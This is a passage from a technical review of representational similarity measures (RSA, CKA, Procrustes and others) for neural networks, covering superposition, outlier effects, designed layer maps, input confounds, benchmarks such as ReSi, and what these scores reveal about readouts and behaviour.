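The paper's analysis of distances is more informative than the RBF test. It keeps the shared neighbours or links and gives each one the weight

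exp(−|log(d/d′)| / τ),

where d and d′ are the distances in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in that model. A smaller τ demands closer agreement. The last two columns show how much of the original score remained:

| τ | Weight if the distances differ by 10% | Neighbour overlap | Spanning-tree overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
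| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores must fall as τ gets smaller, so the decline alone proves nothing. The first row suggests that the distances between shared neighbours typically differ by 15 to 20%. Most distances in a high-dimensional layer are similar anyway, so this agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The rise with model size also became significantly weaker as τ fell, for both scores, which is better evidence. The paper thus supports Gröger's finding that models don't converge on distances, and disputes only the contrast between local and global structure. That contrast partly returned under the strictest setting, τ = 0.0001, where 89.7% of the combinations still showed significant agreement on neighbours, compared with 40.2% for spanning trees.

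*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says there is no consensus on what models are converging on, if they are converging, and points out that activations depend on the inputs chosen for the comparison as well as on the model. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection called the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs in response to both horses and cows at dusk, correlations alone cannot settle whether it represents horses or "horses or cows at dusk". Similarity scores rely on correlations of this kind. The paper suggests studying what models use their representations for.

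### When hard tasks force agreement

Yamins and Nayebi's theory starts from the task and is based on the contravariance principle, which is also the first of Huh's three pressures. Under this principle, the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, and the more similar those solutions must be. If two successive layers match up to an affine map, the first theorem, described earlier, guarantees that every neuron used for the task has a partner in the other network.

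A second theorem explains why whole networks might match. Suppose two networks have no redundant neurons and their final layers match up to an affine map. If the networks differed one layer earlier, the nonlinearity would carry the difference forward and the final layers could not match. The neurons in the earlier layer must therefore match, and the same argument applies to the layer before it, back towards the input. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. The theorem can fail for some weights, but randomly chosen weights have zero probability of being among them. Training doesn't choose weights at random, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it avoids these exceptions.

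In practice, final layers agree only approximately. The theory then limits how many neurons can be badly matched, but the limit includes a factor for every layer between the one being compared and the final one, so it may be uninformative for the early layers of a deep network.

In transformers, zippering makes the residual streams match only up to an affine map. Individual neurons can match inside the feed-forward steps, but not in the residual stream. This agrees with the earlier observation that one can rotate the residual stream without changing the output.

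The theory concerns two networks that solve the same task, so it doesn't directly predict that image and text models converge. The Platonic hypothesis covers networks that solve different tasks set in the same world. Yamins and Nayebi expect much less agreement between such networks and describe the evidence for it as mostly empirical.

Yamins and Nayebi also conclude that the choice of similarity score matters little when tasks are hard enough, except for RSA and CKA. A network can duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies without changing its output, but this changes its similarity matrix. They show that such changes can dominate the raw scores even if the part of the matrix that the task determines is the same in both networks. The missing trend in CKA is therefore compatible with the theory, even though the choice of score decided the result in the reanalysis. They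 propose removing the redundant part before comparing the matrices.

The theory also doesn't explain why wider networks were more similar in the experiments by Kornblith and colleagues. For a fixed task, its guarantee gets weaker as the layers get wider. Yamins and Nayebi argue that large models probably still use a good share of their neurons, because adding capacity keeps improving their predictions. Measuring that share would require experiments such as removing neurons or retraining with narrower layers.

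## When the same features give different matrices

Two networks can represent the same features, or properties of their inputs, and still have very different similarity matrices. This can happen when a layer represents more features than it has neurons. The features then have to overlap, which affects every cosine, and they may overlap differently in the two networks.

### More features than neurons

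A common model treats an activation vector y as a sum of feature directions:

y = Az.

The list z contains the strength of each feature in the input, such as fur, wheels or water in a photograph. Most strengths are zero, because a photograph shows only a few of the things a network can recognise. A is a p × F matrix, where p is the number of neurons and F is the number of features. Each column of A is the direction in activation space for one feature.

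If F is larger than p, the directions can't all be perpendicular, which is called superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the typical case as having far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible combinations of active features. With 1,000 features and at most 10 active at a time, there are more than 10²³ combinations.

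Superposition does not necessarily lose information. According to compressed sensing theory, an algorithm can recover k active features out of F if the number of neurons is at least a constant multiple of k ln(F/k). For 10 active features out of 1,000, k ln(F/k) is about 46, so 100 neurons may be enough to store all 1,000 features.

The dot product of two activation vectors is

yᵢ·yⱼ = (Azᵢ)ᵀ(Azⱼ) = zᵢᵀGzⱼ, with G = AᵀA.

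G is the Gram matrix of the feature directions, so it describes how the network packs its features. Its diagonal entries weight the features that both inputs share. The off-diagonal entries add interference between a feature in the first input and a different feature in the second. The dot product depends on the features alone only if G is the identity matrix.

For example, suppose two networks each store three features in two neurons. The first uses the directions (1, 0) for fur, (0, 1) for wheels and (0.8, 0.6) for water. The second swaps the directions for wheels and water. For three photographs that each contain one feature, the cosines are

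| Pair of photographs | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Fur and wheels | 0 | 0.8 |
| Fur and water | 0.8 | 0 |
| Wheels and water | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both networks can tell all three photographs apart, but the Pearson correlation between their cosines is −0.85.

### How low the scores can be

Suppose two networks represent the same F features with the packing matrices G₁ and G₂. If the features are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the score for many inputs follows in three steps:

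1. The covariances between the neurons of the two networks are the entries of A₁A₂ᵀ.
2. The numerator of linear CKA is the sum of the squared covariances, ‖A₁A₂ᵀ‖² = tr(A₁A₂ᵀA₂A₁ᵀ) = tr(G₁G₂).
3. The same calculation within each network gives the two norms in the denominator, ‖G₁‖ and ‖G₂‖.

Therefore

CKA ≈ tr(G₁G₂) / (‖G₁‖ ‖G₂‖),

which is the cosine between the two packing matrices. The features themselves have dropped out. Pearson RSA on raw dot products has the same limit if the features are independent and also have a mean of zero. Sparse features that are never negative violate the last condition. This doesn't matter for linear CKA, which centres the activations.

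If the feature directions in both networks are random and independent, the cosine between G₁ and G₂ is about p/(F + p), or roughly p/F when there are many more features than neurons. For 1,000 shared features in 100 neurons, the cosine is 100/1,100 ≈ 0.09. It would be 1 if every feature had its own neuron in both networks.

The score is low because, for most pairs of inputs, interference affects the cosine more than shared features do. Suppose each input has 10 of the 1,000 features active, all equally strong. Two inputs then share 0.1 features on average, and variation in the number they share gives the cosines a standard deviation of about 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.03. Interference, which is unrelated between the two networks, adds variation with a standard deviation of about 1/√100 = 0.1. The variance common to both networks is therefore 0.001/(0.001 + 0.01) of the total, which is again 0.09.

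Two networks with no features in common would score 0 with enough inputs, so a shuffling test could still detect the relationship behind a score of 0.09. But someone could mistake 0.09 for evidence that the networks represent mostly different things.

Simulations with 1,000 features confirm the decline. Each simulation packed the same features into two networks at random, and RSA, CKA and linear regression all gave lower scores as the layers got narrower. There were 200 pairs of packings for each width, with between 2 and 64 active features. The simulated features were never negative, so the trend doesn't seem to depend on their having a mean of zero.

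The formula may help explain why larger models agree more, one of the observations behind the convergence hypothesis. For a fixed number of features, a wider layer has less interference. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* compared 30 representations, using the same number of features for each, and found smaller overlaps between feature directions in wider models. But larger models probably also represent more features, and the score depends on the ratio of neurons to features.

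### Rank reversal

Suppose now that each network has F features but only a fraction u of them are shared. With random packings, the covariances come only from the shared features, so CKA falls to about u × p/(F + p). The table gives the result for networks with 1,000 features each:

| Neurons in each network | All 1,000 features shared | 700 features shared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 300 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
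| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Two 300-neuron networks that share 700 features have a CKA of 0.16, which is higher than the CKA of two 100-neuron networks that share all their features. As a measure of shared features, CKA therefore ranks these pairs in the wrong order.

The reversal can occur even if only one network changes. If the first network has 450 neurons, the corresponding formula gives 0.20 for a second network with 150 neurons and all the same features, but 0.22 for one with 450 neurons and only 700 of those features. Simulations that varied the second network's width and the fraction of features it shared with the first also produced reversals.

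Networks with the same width and the same number of features are safer to compare, because under this model their average score rises with the number of shared features. But nobody knows how many features a trained network has, so equal width alone doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

### Real features are not independent

The figure of 0.09 depends on assuming that features occur independently. In real photographs, fur, ears and tails tend to appear together, so two dogs share many features while a dog and a truck share few. This greatly increases the variation in the cosines that both networks share. If this shared variation had a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.03, the same interference of 0.1 would leave a correlation of 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8. Superposition should therefore have little effect on the broad groups in a varied set of inputs. It has more effect within a group,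 where the inputs differ less.

Correlations between features also affect how a network packs them. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to store which words occur in internet texts. The networks arranged the words according to which ones appear together, so the interference between them was often helpful. If such arrangements follow from the data, networks trained on similar data should pack their features similarly.

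Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this directly by training small networks from different random starting weights and comparing the cosines between their feature directions, which amounts to comparing the packing matrices. The arrangements varied greatly when the features were independent but were nearly the same when the features had a strong common pattern of correlations. The assumption behind the 0.09 is therefore the case in which packings differ most.

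They found similar agreement in image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output, using the output weights for each class as the feature directions. Across four image collections, the cosine matrices of networks trained from different starting weights had correlations between 0.80 and 0.99. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.99 with two neurons and 0.80 with ten, so tighter packing made the matrices more alike. However, these directions represent a few classes defined by the training labels, and there may be more ways to arrange the thousands of features in a middle layer.

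Language models show weaker agreement. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, extracted features from two models, paired those that responded to the same tokens, and applied RSA to the directions of the paired features. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs. Before scoring, they removed features that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, and pairs whose most strongly activating tokens had no word in common. This typically left about 20% of the pairs, so the full sets of features may agree less.

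Even weak agreement of this kind would raise the score. With 1,000 features in 100 neurons, a correlation of 0.2 between the off-diagonal entries of the packing matrices would raise it from 0.09 to about 0.27.

### Comparing features instead of neurons

If one could recover z from the activations, one could compute the similarity matrix from the features, and the packing would not affect it. Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover z by rewriting the activations as a combination of a few active features.

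The approach works well on artificial data. In simulations with 1,024 features, of which 32 or 64 were active, the agreement between two networks was near 1 when the autoencoders learned from the true features. This held until the layers became too narrow to recover the features. Autoencoders that learned only from the activations came close to this result and gave clearly higher agreement than the raw activations. Their number of features and number of active features matched the true values, an advantage that real applications lack.

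A further test used 630 pairs of layers from DINO and CLIP vision models and 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Linear regressions predicted one layer's activations from either the other layer's activations or its autoencoder features. In most cases, the features gave better predictions.

This is only weak evidence about similarity matrices, because regression doesn't compare them. The choice of autoencoders also favoured the features. Each pair of autoencoders trained together, partly to reconstruct one layer's activations from the other layer's features, so training pushed the features towards what the regression later measured. There were also twice as many features as neurons, which gave the regression more inputs. The features might therefore have done better than the neurons even without superposition.

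*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* trained a separate autoencoder for each network. Its main score is the average correlation between matched neurons in two networks. Superposition lowers this score because a neuron that combines three features equally has a correlation of only 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 with a neuron that represents one of them. In the toy models with 64 features, switching from neurons to autoencoder features greatly increased the score for networks with 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it for those with 8. The 8-neuron networks had few features in common, which may explain the drop.

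The results for real image classifiers were also mixed. When two networks had different starting weights, their features matched better than their neurons in both tested layers of a vision transformer and in a deep layer of a ResNet-50, but worse in a middle layer of the ResNet. Features from one network usually predicted the other network's neurons better than neurons did. But features mostly predicted features less well than neurons predicted neurons, perhaps because the errors of two autoencoders add up. Using features also improved predictions of human brain responses to photographs, by 13.9% for the ResNet and 3.5% for the transformer in the person whose results the paper highlights.

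These gains probably overstate the benefit for RSA and CKA. Rotating the activations lowers the score for matched neurons even without superposition, but does not change RSA on cosines or CKA. The paper leaves extending its theory to RSA for future work.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* provides the most relevant evidence because it measures nearest-neighbour overlap, which depends only on the order of the entries in a similarity matrix. The experiment trained a separate autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of the 30 representations and compared the representations on samples of 1,000 captioned photographs. The overlap between the ten nearest neighbours was usually higher with the features than with the original activations, especially between images and text. Part of this gain may come from centring, since the autoencoders subtract a mean before extracting features,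 and centring alone raised the overlap for all pairs of models.

With 100 neighbours instead of ten, the features consistently gave a lower overlap. The paper attributes this to models agreeing only locally. It also leaves CKA on the features uninterpreted because they are sparse and never negative, which strongly constrains their geometry. So there is no good evidence yet that autoencoder features make whole similarity matrices more alike in real networks.

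Autoencoders can also introduce differences. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same layer with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if both autoencoders had a closely matching version of it. Autoencoders with about 33,000 features, trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of them. Those with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. The overlap was smaller for larger autoencoders and for the TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of features active. Several of the experiments above used TopK autoencoders.

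Such differences can change a similarity matrix. Suppose one autoencoder has a single feature for dogs and another has separate features for poodles and terriers. If no other features are active, a poodle and a terrier have a cosine of 1 in the first autoencoder and 0 in the second. Training two autoencoders on the same layer and comparing their similarity matrices is therefore a useful control. The score from that comparison is a realistic ceiling for comparisons between different networks.

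## When similar matrices hide different computations

Two networks can have almost identical similarity matrices while relying on different properties of their inputs. A network's similarity matrices can also change drastically while its outputs stay the same. Similarity scores can therefore mislead researchers, who often take a high score as evidence that two networks work in the same way and a low score as evidence that they don't.

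### Moving a few inputs far away

*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens to CKA when the same vector is added to the activation vectors of some inputs. This doesn't change the next layer's output if that layer's weights are perpendicular to the added vector. Suppose the original activations X are centred and the added vector is cv, where v has length one and c is very large.

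1. The shift now accounts for nearly all of the variance, so the centred Gram matrix of the new layer is close to a multiple of mmᵀ. The list m has one value for all the moved inputs and another for all the rest, and sums to zero.
2. CKA with the original matrix K is therefore close to mᵀKm / (‖m‖² ‖K‖). This is large only if the original layer already separated the two groups strongly.
3. Multiplying this out gives

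ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖μ‖²/ℓ² × √γ.

Here ρ is the share of inputs that stayed in place, μ is their mean activation vector, ℓ² is the average squared length of all the original vectors, and γ is the effective dimension.

If only one of the n activation vectors moves, and it started at a typical length, the limit is √γ/(n − 1). With 10,000 inputs and γ = 100, this is 0.001, although the other 9,999 vectors are identical in both layers. But the vector has to move a long way. A shift of about 32 typical lengths, in a direction that no other input uses, lowers CKA to 0.71. Such outliers do occur. Nguyen and colleagues found images in ordinary ResNets whose projections were orders of magnitude above the median.

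Dividing each vector by its length protects against a single outlier by limiting its effect to one row and one column of the matrix. But if many inputs shift in the same direction, their cosines with one another still approach 1.

Davari's team tested both kinds of shift on a nine-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, using 10,000 training images and the last layer before the output. They found the boundaries that best separate the ten classes in that layer, then moved all of one class's activations in a direction that crosses none of them. CKA between the original and shifted activations quickly fell towards 0, even though the same linear classifier was over 90% accurate on both. Moving a single image's activations had the same effect at much larger distances.

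They also shifted one of two artificial clouds of 10,000 points each, which brought CKA below 0.2 with dot products and with most RBF kernels. CKA was unaffected only with an RBF kernel whose bandwidth was 0.2 times the median distance. But with such a small bandwidth, the similarity matrix is almost the identity matrix, so hardly anything would change it.

### Designing a layer map

In another experiment, Davari and colleagues chose a map of CKA scores between layers and trained a network to produce it. They started with a CIFAR-10 network that had an accuracy of 85.9% and trained it further to match the map while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. Accuracy was 85.5% when they made all layers look alike and 85.4% when they made them look as different as possible. They also produced maps resembling a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%.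 When they gave wide ResNets the maps of a narrow one, which lack the patterns that researchers associate with width, accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

In the last hidden layer of one manipulated network, training had achieved this by moving a group of images from a single class far away from the others. The training goal did not specify such a shift.

Ordinary training doesn't optimize for a particular map, so these results don't imply that published maps are wrong. They also show less about computation than about behaviour, because the weights changed and a network with the same accuracy may well compute its answers differently. Davari and colleagues say they don't intend to cast doubt on CKA in general, and urge caution mainly when nobody knows how a model was produced, as with many downloaded models.

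### Adding irrelevant activity

A network can also lower its similarity score by adding activity that it never uses. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) found this in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*. To find new solutions to familiar tasks, they trained recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at every time step, and penalised a new network for being similar to an earlier one. With CKA as the penalty, the new network could keep the old solution and mask it with strong noise in other neurons.

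Suppose the shared activity lies in k dimensions and the comparison uses P inputs (the number called n elsewhere). If the noise is very strong and spreads over many more dimensions than there are inputs, the noisy layer's Gram matrix approaches a multiple of the identity matrix. The CKA between K and the identity matrix is

tr K / (‖K‖ √P) = √(γ/P) ≤ √(k/P),

because γ can't exceed the number of dimensions. With k = 10 and P = 10,000, the score is at most about 0.03, although one layer contains an exact copy of the other's activity. Even this remainder comes from having too few inputs, so debiased CKA would be close to 0.

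Even moderate noise can lower CKA sharply. If the shared activity has ten directions of variance 1 and the noise adds ten directions of variance 10, CKA falls to 1/√101 ≈ 0.10 with many inputs. A later layer that gives the noisy neurons zero weight still receives the same information.

Linear regression detects the copy when it predicts the clean layer from the noisy one, because that prediction is perfect. In the other direction, the clean layer can't predict the noise. Qian and Pehlevan therefore penalised the new network for predicting the old one well, which ruled out such copies. In one of their tasks, networks had to add up whichever of two noisy signals a cue indicated. All the standard networks stored the running total in lines of almost stable states, whatever their starting weights. The penalised network used oscillations instead, so the task has at least two quite different solutions.

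### Symmetries in the inputs

In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) describe a more natural way for equivalent networks to have different matrices. Suppose four ReLU neurons, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart, represent a direction on a circle. Each neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or zero if that cosine is negative. The only free choice is the angle φ by which all four preferred directions are rotated together.

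With four inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and φ = 0, each input activates one neuron, so all cosines between different inputs are 0. If φ = 45 degrees, each input activates two neurons equally and shares one with each neighbour, so neighbouring inputs have a cosine of 0.5. For φ between 0 and 90 degrees, the cosine between neighbours is sin φ cos φ. A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly at any φ if its weights turn with the neurons.

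Turning the inputs leaves the matrix unchanged only if it rotates all the activation vectors together, and with ReLU neurons it usually doesn't. Adding neurons reduces the variation. If each neuron still responds to half of the circle, the cosine of two inputs 90 degrees apart varies by 0.5 with four neurons, by 0.10 with eight and by 0.02 with sixteen. But the variation stays large if the neurons respond to narrower ranges, and training can reduce the effective number of neurons. In one run, 15 neurons gradually lined up in four directions, and the matrix kept drifting as training continued.

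The effect also appeared with images. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small autoencoders on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. Pairs of networks that differed more in φ had lower CKA (r = −0.91), but φ had no clear relation to how accurately a network reconstructed the images (r = 0.03).

This equivalence holds only when the task treats all rotations alike. If a network has to tell upright characters from tilted ones, a difference in φ may matter. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also found that the matrices of standard image models change with the rotation of the input, but they don't claim that those models treat the rotations as equivalent.

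### Small differences with large effects

Two layers can have a high similarity score but support different computations if they differ only in a direction with little variance. This is the opposite of the earlier cases, where networks that did the same thing scored low. Suppose a layer has ten directions of variance 1, plus one of variance 0.01 that distinguishes edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. After the weak direction is deleted, the layer still has a CKA of 0.999995 with the original, but a classifier that relied on that direction can only guess.

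This also happens in trained networks. Davari's team reports that in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted low-variance directions from real layers. CKA hardly changed, even when the deletion substantially reduced the accuracy of classifiers trained on the activations.

The directions with the most variance are not always the most important, because training gives some features more variance than others. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) studied networks that had to compute several features of their inputs at once. How much variance a feature explained in the activations depended on its complexity, how common it was, where it appeared in the input and when the network learned it. Simple features tended to explain more variance than complex ones, even though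 the network computed both. Since CKA gives the most weight to high-variance directions, it can overstate the similarity of networks that share only a simple feature and understate the similarity of those that share only a complex one.

Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers may concentrate on the features that are easiest to detect and overlook others that matter just as much for the network's behaviour. The easy features do play a causal role in what networks do, and a network's bias towards them also influences which features it will use when it learns another task.

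### Inputs that make different networks agree

Two networks can also have similar matrices because of the inputs a researcher happened to choose. Suppose one network responds only to surface and the other only to shape, and the inputs are a balloon, a light bulb and a dog. The balloon and the bulb are glossy and round, and the dog is neither. Both networks group the balloon with the bulb, so their matrices are identical.

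A better set of inputs would include every combination, such as a balloon (glossy and round), a car (glossy but not round), a tennis ball (round but not glossy) and a dog (neither). The first network now groups the balloon with the car, and the second groups it with the tennis ball. The Pearson correlation between the two networks' cosines is −0.5, and their CKA is 0.

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call the false agreement a mimic effect and its dependence on the inputs a modulation effect. They demonstrated both with image classifiers on CIFAR-10. They trained a normal network and measured how far apart it placed the ten classes. Then they added one coloured pixel to every training image, at the same position for all images in a class, and trained more networks on these images. In one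 version, the pixels were far apart for classes that the normal network placed far apart.

The new networks relied entirely on the pixel, classifying perfectly when it was present and at about chance when it was missing. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the first new network and the normal network was nearly as high as between two normal networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions didn't match the normal network's distances or when the test images had no pixel.

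Dujmović and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. A network that relied on a small patch in each image matched the monkeys' brains as well as a network trained on natural images did, as long as the positions of the patches mirrored the distances in the brain data.

The last experiment chose the positions using the hierarchy of categories in a popular set of test images instead of the brain data. It placed pixels for faces close to those for bodies and far from those for inanimate objects. The resulting network again matched human brain data as well as a normal one did. This makes the problem more plausible, since many properties of natural images probably follow the same hierarchy. For example, cats and dogs resemble each other in colour, texture and shape more than either resembles a ship.

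They conclude that inferring a shared mechanism from a high RSA score is an error that is "not just possible but also probable". Their experiments are better evidence that the error is possible than that it is probable. They designed the confounds and trained networks to rely only on them, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet identified a confound behind the published matches between networks and brains.

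The results also revive the dispute between Churchland and his critics Fodor and Lepore. If the content of a representation consists of its relations to other representations, two networks with the same similarity matrix represent the same things by definition. A network that responds only to the pixels would then represent animals and vehicles in the same way as a normal one, as long as the pixels are present. Most neuroscientists want to know which properties of the world a system responds to, and they can't determine that from the matrix alone.

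### The same information in different neurons

Two layers that contain the same information may distribute it differently across their neurons. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) distinguish decoding, which is what one can read out from all the neurons together, from encoding, which is how individual neurons respond. To describe the encoding, they represent each neuron as a point and place neurons with similar responses close together. In some populations the points form separate clusters, while in others they spread out continuously.

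They compare two such clouds of neurons using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which measures how well the distances within one cloud can match those within the other. It doesn't require knowing in advance which neurons correspond.

They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and gave half of them an extra goal that pushed neurons to specialise in one digit. With 20 networks of each kind, the comparison with ordinary networks gave

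| Score | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialised neurons |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |

Both kinds of network recognised about 98.5% of the digits. The specialised networks had less overlap between the pathways for different digits. They also did slightly worse on heavily blurred digits, averaging 28.2% accuracy compared with 31.8%, but the difference was not significant at any single level of blur.

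The usual scores partly reflected the change. With a stronger push towards specialisation, CKA with an ordinary network fell to 0.936 and RSA to 0.897. The extra goal also sharpened the neurons' responses and changed their connections, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of clustering.

The same team analysed recordings of 1,139 neurons in the retina and 630 in the primary visual cortex (V1) from mice that watched moving gratings and patterns. The retinal neurons form clusters that correspond to known cell types, while the V1 neurons form a continuum. For both, a well-chosen 5% of the neurons reproduced the full population's RSA and CKA structure almost perfectly, and even random samples came close.

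Bertram and colleagues then drew samples of about 100 neurons each, some spread over the whole cloud and others taken from a few tight neighbourhoods within it. Nearly all the decoding scores were close to their maximum for both kinds of sample, in the retina, in V1 and in recordings from five visual areas of the mouse cortex. The Gromov–Wasserstein similarity to the full population was consistently higher for the samples that covered the whole cloud. One decoding score, the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier, also differed in some cases. For V1 gratings, it fell from 0.80 to 0.20 with the tightly clustered sample.

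These comparisons are between a population and a part of itself, so a high score is not necessarily a mistake. Someone estimating a brain region's similarity matrix from a few electrodes would want a high score. But the mouse data show that RSA and CKA can't reveal which types of neuron are missing, which is a serious gap for questions about the circuit. Bertram and colleagues do not claim that their own measure identifies circuits, and they have not yet tested it against known circuit differences between systems.

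### What the scores say about readouts

These failures don't make the scores meaningless. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, whose result on Procrustes distance came up earlier, showed in 2024 that CKA, CCA and Procrustes all measure how well the best linear readouts of two layers agree. For CKA, a short calculation shows why:

1. Assign a random target value to each input, with mean 0 and variance 1, and collect the values in a list t.
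2. Train a linear readout of the centred activations X to predict t, with a strong penalty on large weights. The best weights are then proportional to Xᵀt, so the predictions are proportional to XXᵀt = Kt. For the other layer they are proportional to Lt.
3. The dot product of the two sets of predictions is tᵀKLt. Its average over random targets is tr(KL), which is the numerator of CKA.
4. The average squared lengths of the predictions are ‖K‖² and ‖L‖², whose square roots form the denominator.

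A CKA of 0.9 therefore means that, averaged over random tasks, simple readouts of the two layers make very similar predictions. This average can hide differences on a particular task, such as the mushroom classifier's. Its readout needs large weights to amplify a weak direction, and the penalty discourages large weights.

### Agreement with behaviour

Experiments with trained networks also support some of the scores. Ding and colleagues compared layers of the language model BERT at different depths and from training runs with different random starting weights. The accuracy of a classifier trained on a layer's activations depended strongly on the layer's depth and little on the starting weights. A good score should reflect these differences, and CKA and Procrustes distance did so better than a weighted version of CCA.

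Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, ran a broader test with 19 vision models and 20 image datasets. They trained a linear classifier on a late layer of each model and recorded its answers. For every pair of models, they then compared the similarity of the activations with the similarity of the answers, including which images the models got wrong and which classes they confused. The average correlations were

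| Score | Correlation with similarity of behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear regression | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Different measures of behaviour had an average correlation of 0.85 with one another, compared with 0.58 for the similarity scores. Linear regression probably did badly because it is too flexible. It can even predict the activations of untrained networks from those of trained ones.

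Two features of the design favour Procrustes, CKA and RSA. The models included untrained versions of four architectures, and these three scores were also the best at separating trained from untrained models. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect this easy distinction, and the scores may be less reliable for comparing two good models. The study also used linear classifiers to read out behaviour, and CKA measures agreement between linear readouts, as the calculation above shows. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that a different readout could change the ranking.

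Cloos and colleagues optimised artificial data to resemble brain activity according to various scores. They found that data could score highly on linear regression and CKA without encoding the variables that mattered for the task. So a correlation across many networks doesn't guarantee that any particular high score reflects a shared function.

### The ReSi benchmark

The most systematic comparison so far is *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 24 similarity measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, texts and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Nobody knows the true similarity of two neural networks, so the benchmark uses six situations where it is reasonable to expect some networks to be more alike than others.

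Two tests use networks that differ only in their random seed, and check whether networks with less similar activations also differ more in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three others use groups of networks trained differently, with partly random labels, artificial shortcuts to the right answer, or altered copies of the inputs. Networks from the same group should be more similar than networks from different groups. The sixth test checks whether neighbouring layers are more similar than distant ones.

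The table gives examples for three measures. Each cell shows the result for BERT on film reviews, then the result for the image classifier ResNet-18. Jaccard similarity is the version of nearest-neighbour overlap that divides by the number of inputs in either set. In the rows for labels, shortcuts and altered inputs, 1 means perfect separation of the groups. The other rows show rank correlations.

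| Test | CKA | RSA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.23 / 0.06 | 0.17 / −0.11 |
| Difference in predictions | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.44 / 0.12 | 0.54 / 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.48 / 0.75 | 0.35 / 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.47 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 1.00 |
| Altered inputs | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.61 / 0.98 | 0.39 / 0.79 |
| Order of layers | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.55 |

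No measure is best for every kind of data. Over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity ranked first for images, and another neighbour-based measure ranked first for graphs. Procrustes distance on centred and rescaled activations always ranked in the top half. Results can also differ between studies. The 2023 survey by Klabunde and colleagues cites a test in which a topological score called RTD tracked functional differences better than CKA. In the two examples above, however, RTD tracked differences in predictions less well than CKA did.

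The weak correlations in the first two rows matter most for whether we can infer similar behaviour from similar activations. Among networks that differ only in their random seed, the similarity scores poorly predict which pairs will differ in accuracy, and only somewhat better predict which pairs will give different answers.

The same similarity score can detect a shortcut or miss it, depending on whether the test images separate the shortcut from the real feature. ReSi assigns the shortcuts in its test images at random, so networks that use them respond differently from networks that don't, which explains the perfect scores for shortcuts in ResNet-18. In the experiments of Dujmović's team, the shortcut was a single pixel that always agreed with the class, and RSA did not reveal that a network relied on it.

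The benchmark covers only classification tasks, and every test except the one on layer order uses the last hidden layer. Klabunde and colleagues can't fully control what the networks learn, so two networks from the same group may still work differently inside.

### What interventions add

A similarity matrix records how activations vary with the inputs, but not what later layers do with them. Researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes to find that out.

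One method is to remove a direction from a layer's activations and run the rest of the network as usual. If v is a unit vector and h an activation vector, replacing h with h − (h·v)v removes the component of h along v. In the earlier examples, the effects on the output are the opposite of what CKA would suggest. Removing the weak mushroom direction ruins the classification but hardly changes the matrix, while removing the strong noise that a network ignores changes the matrix a great deal but doesn't affect the output.

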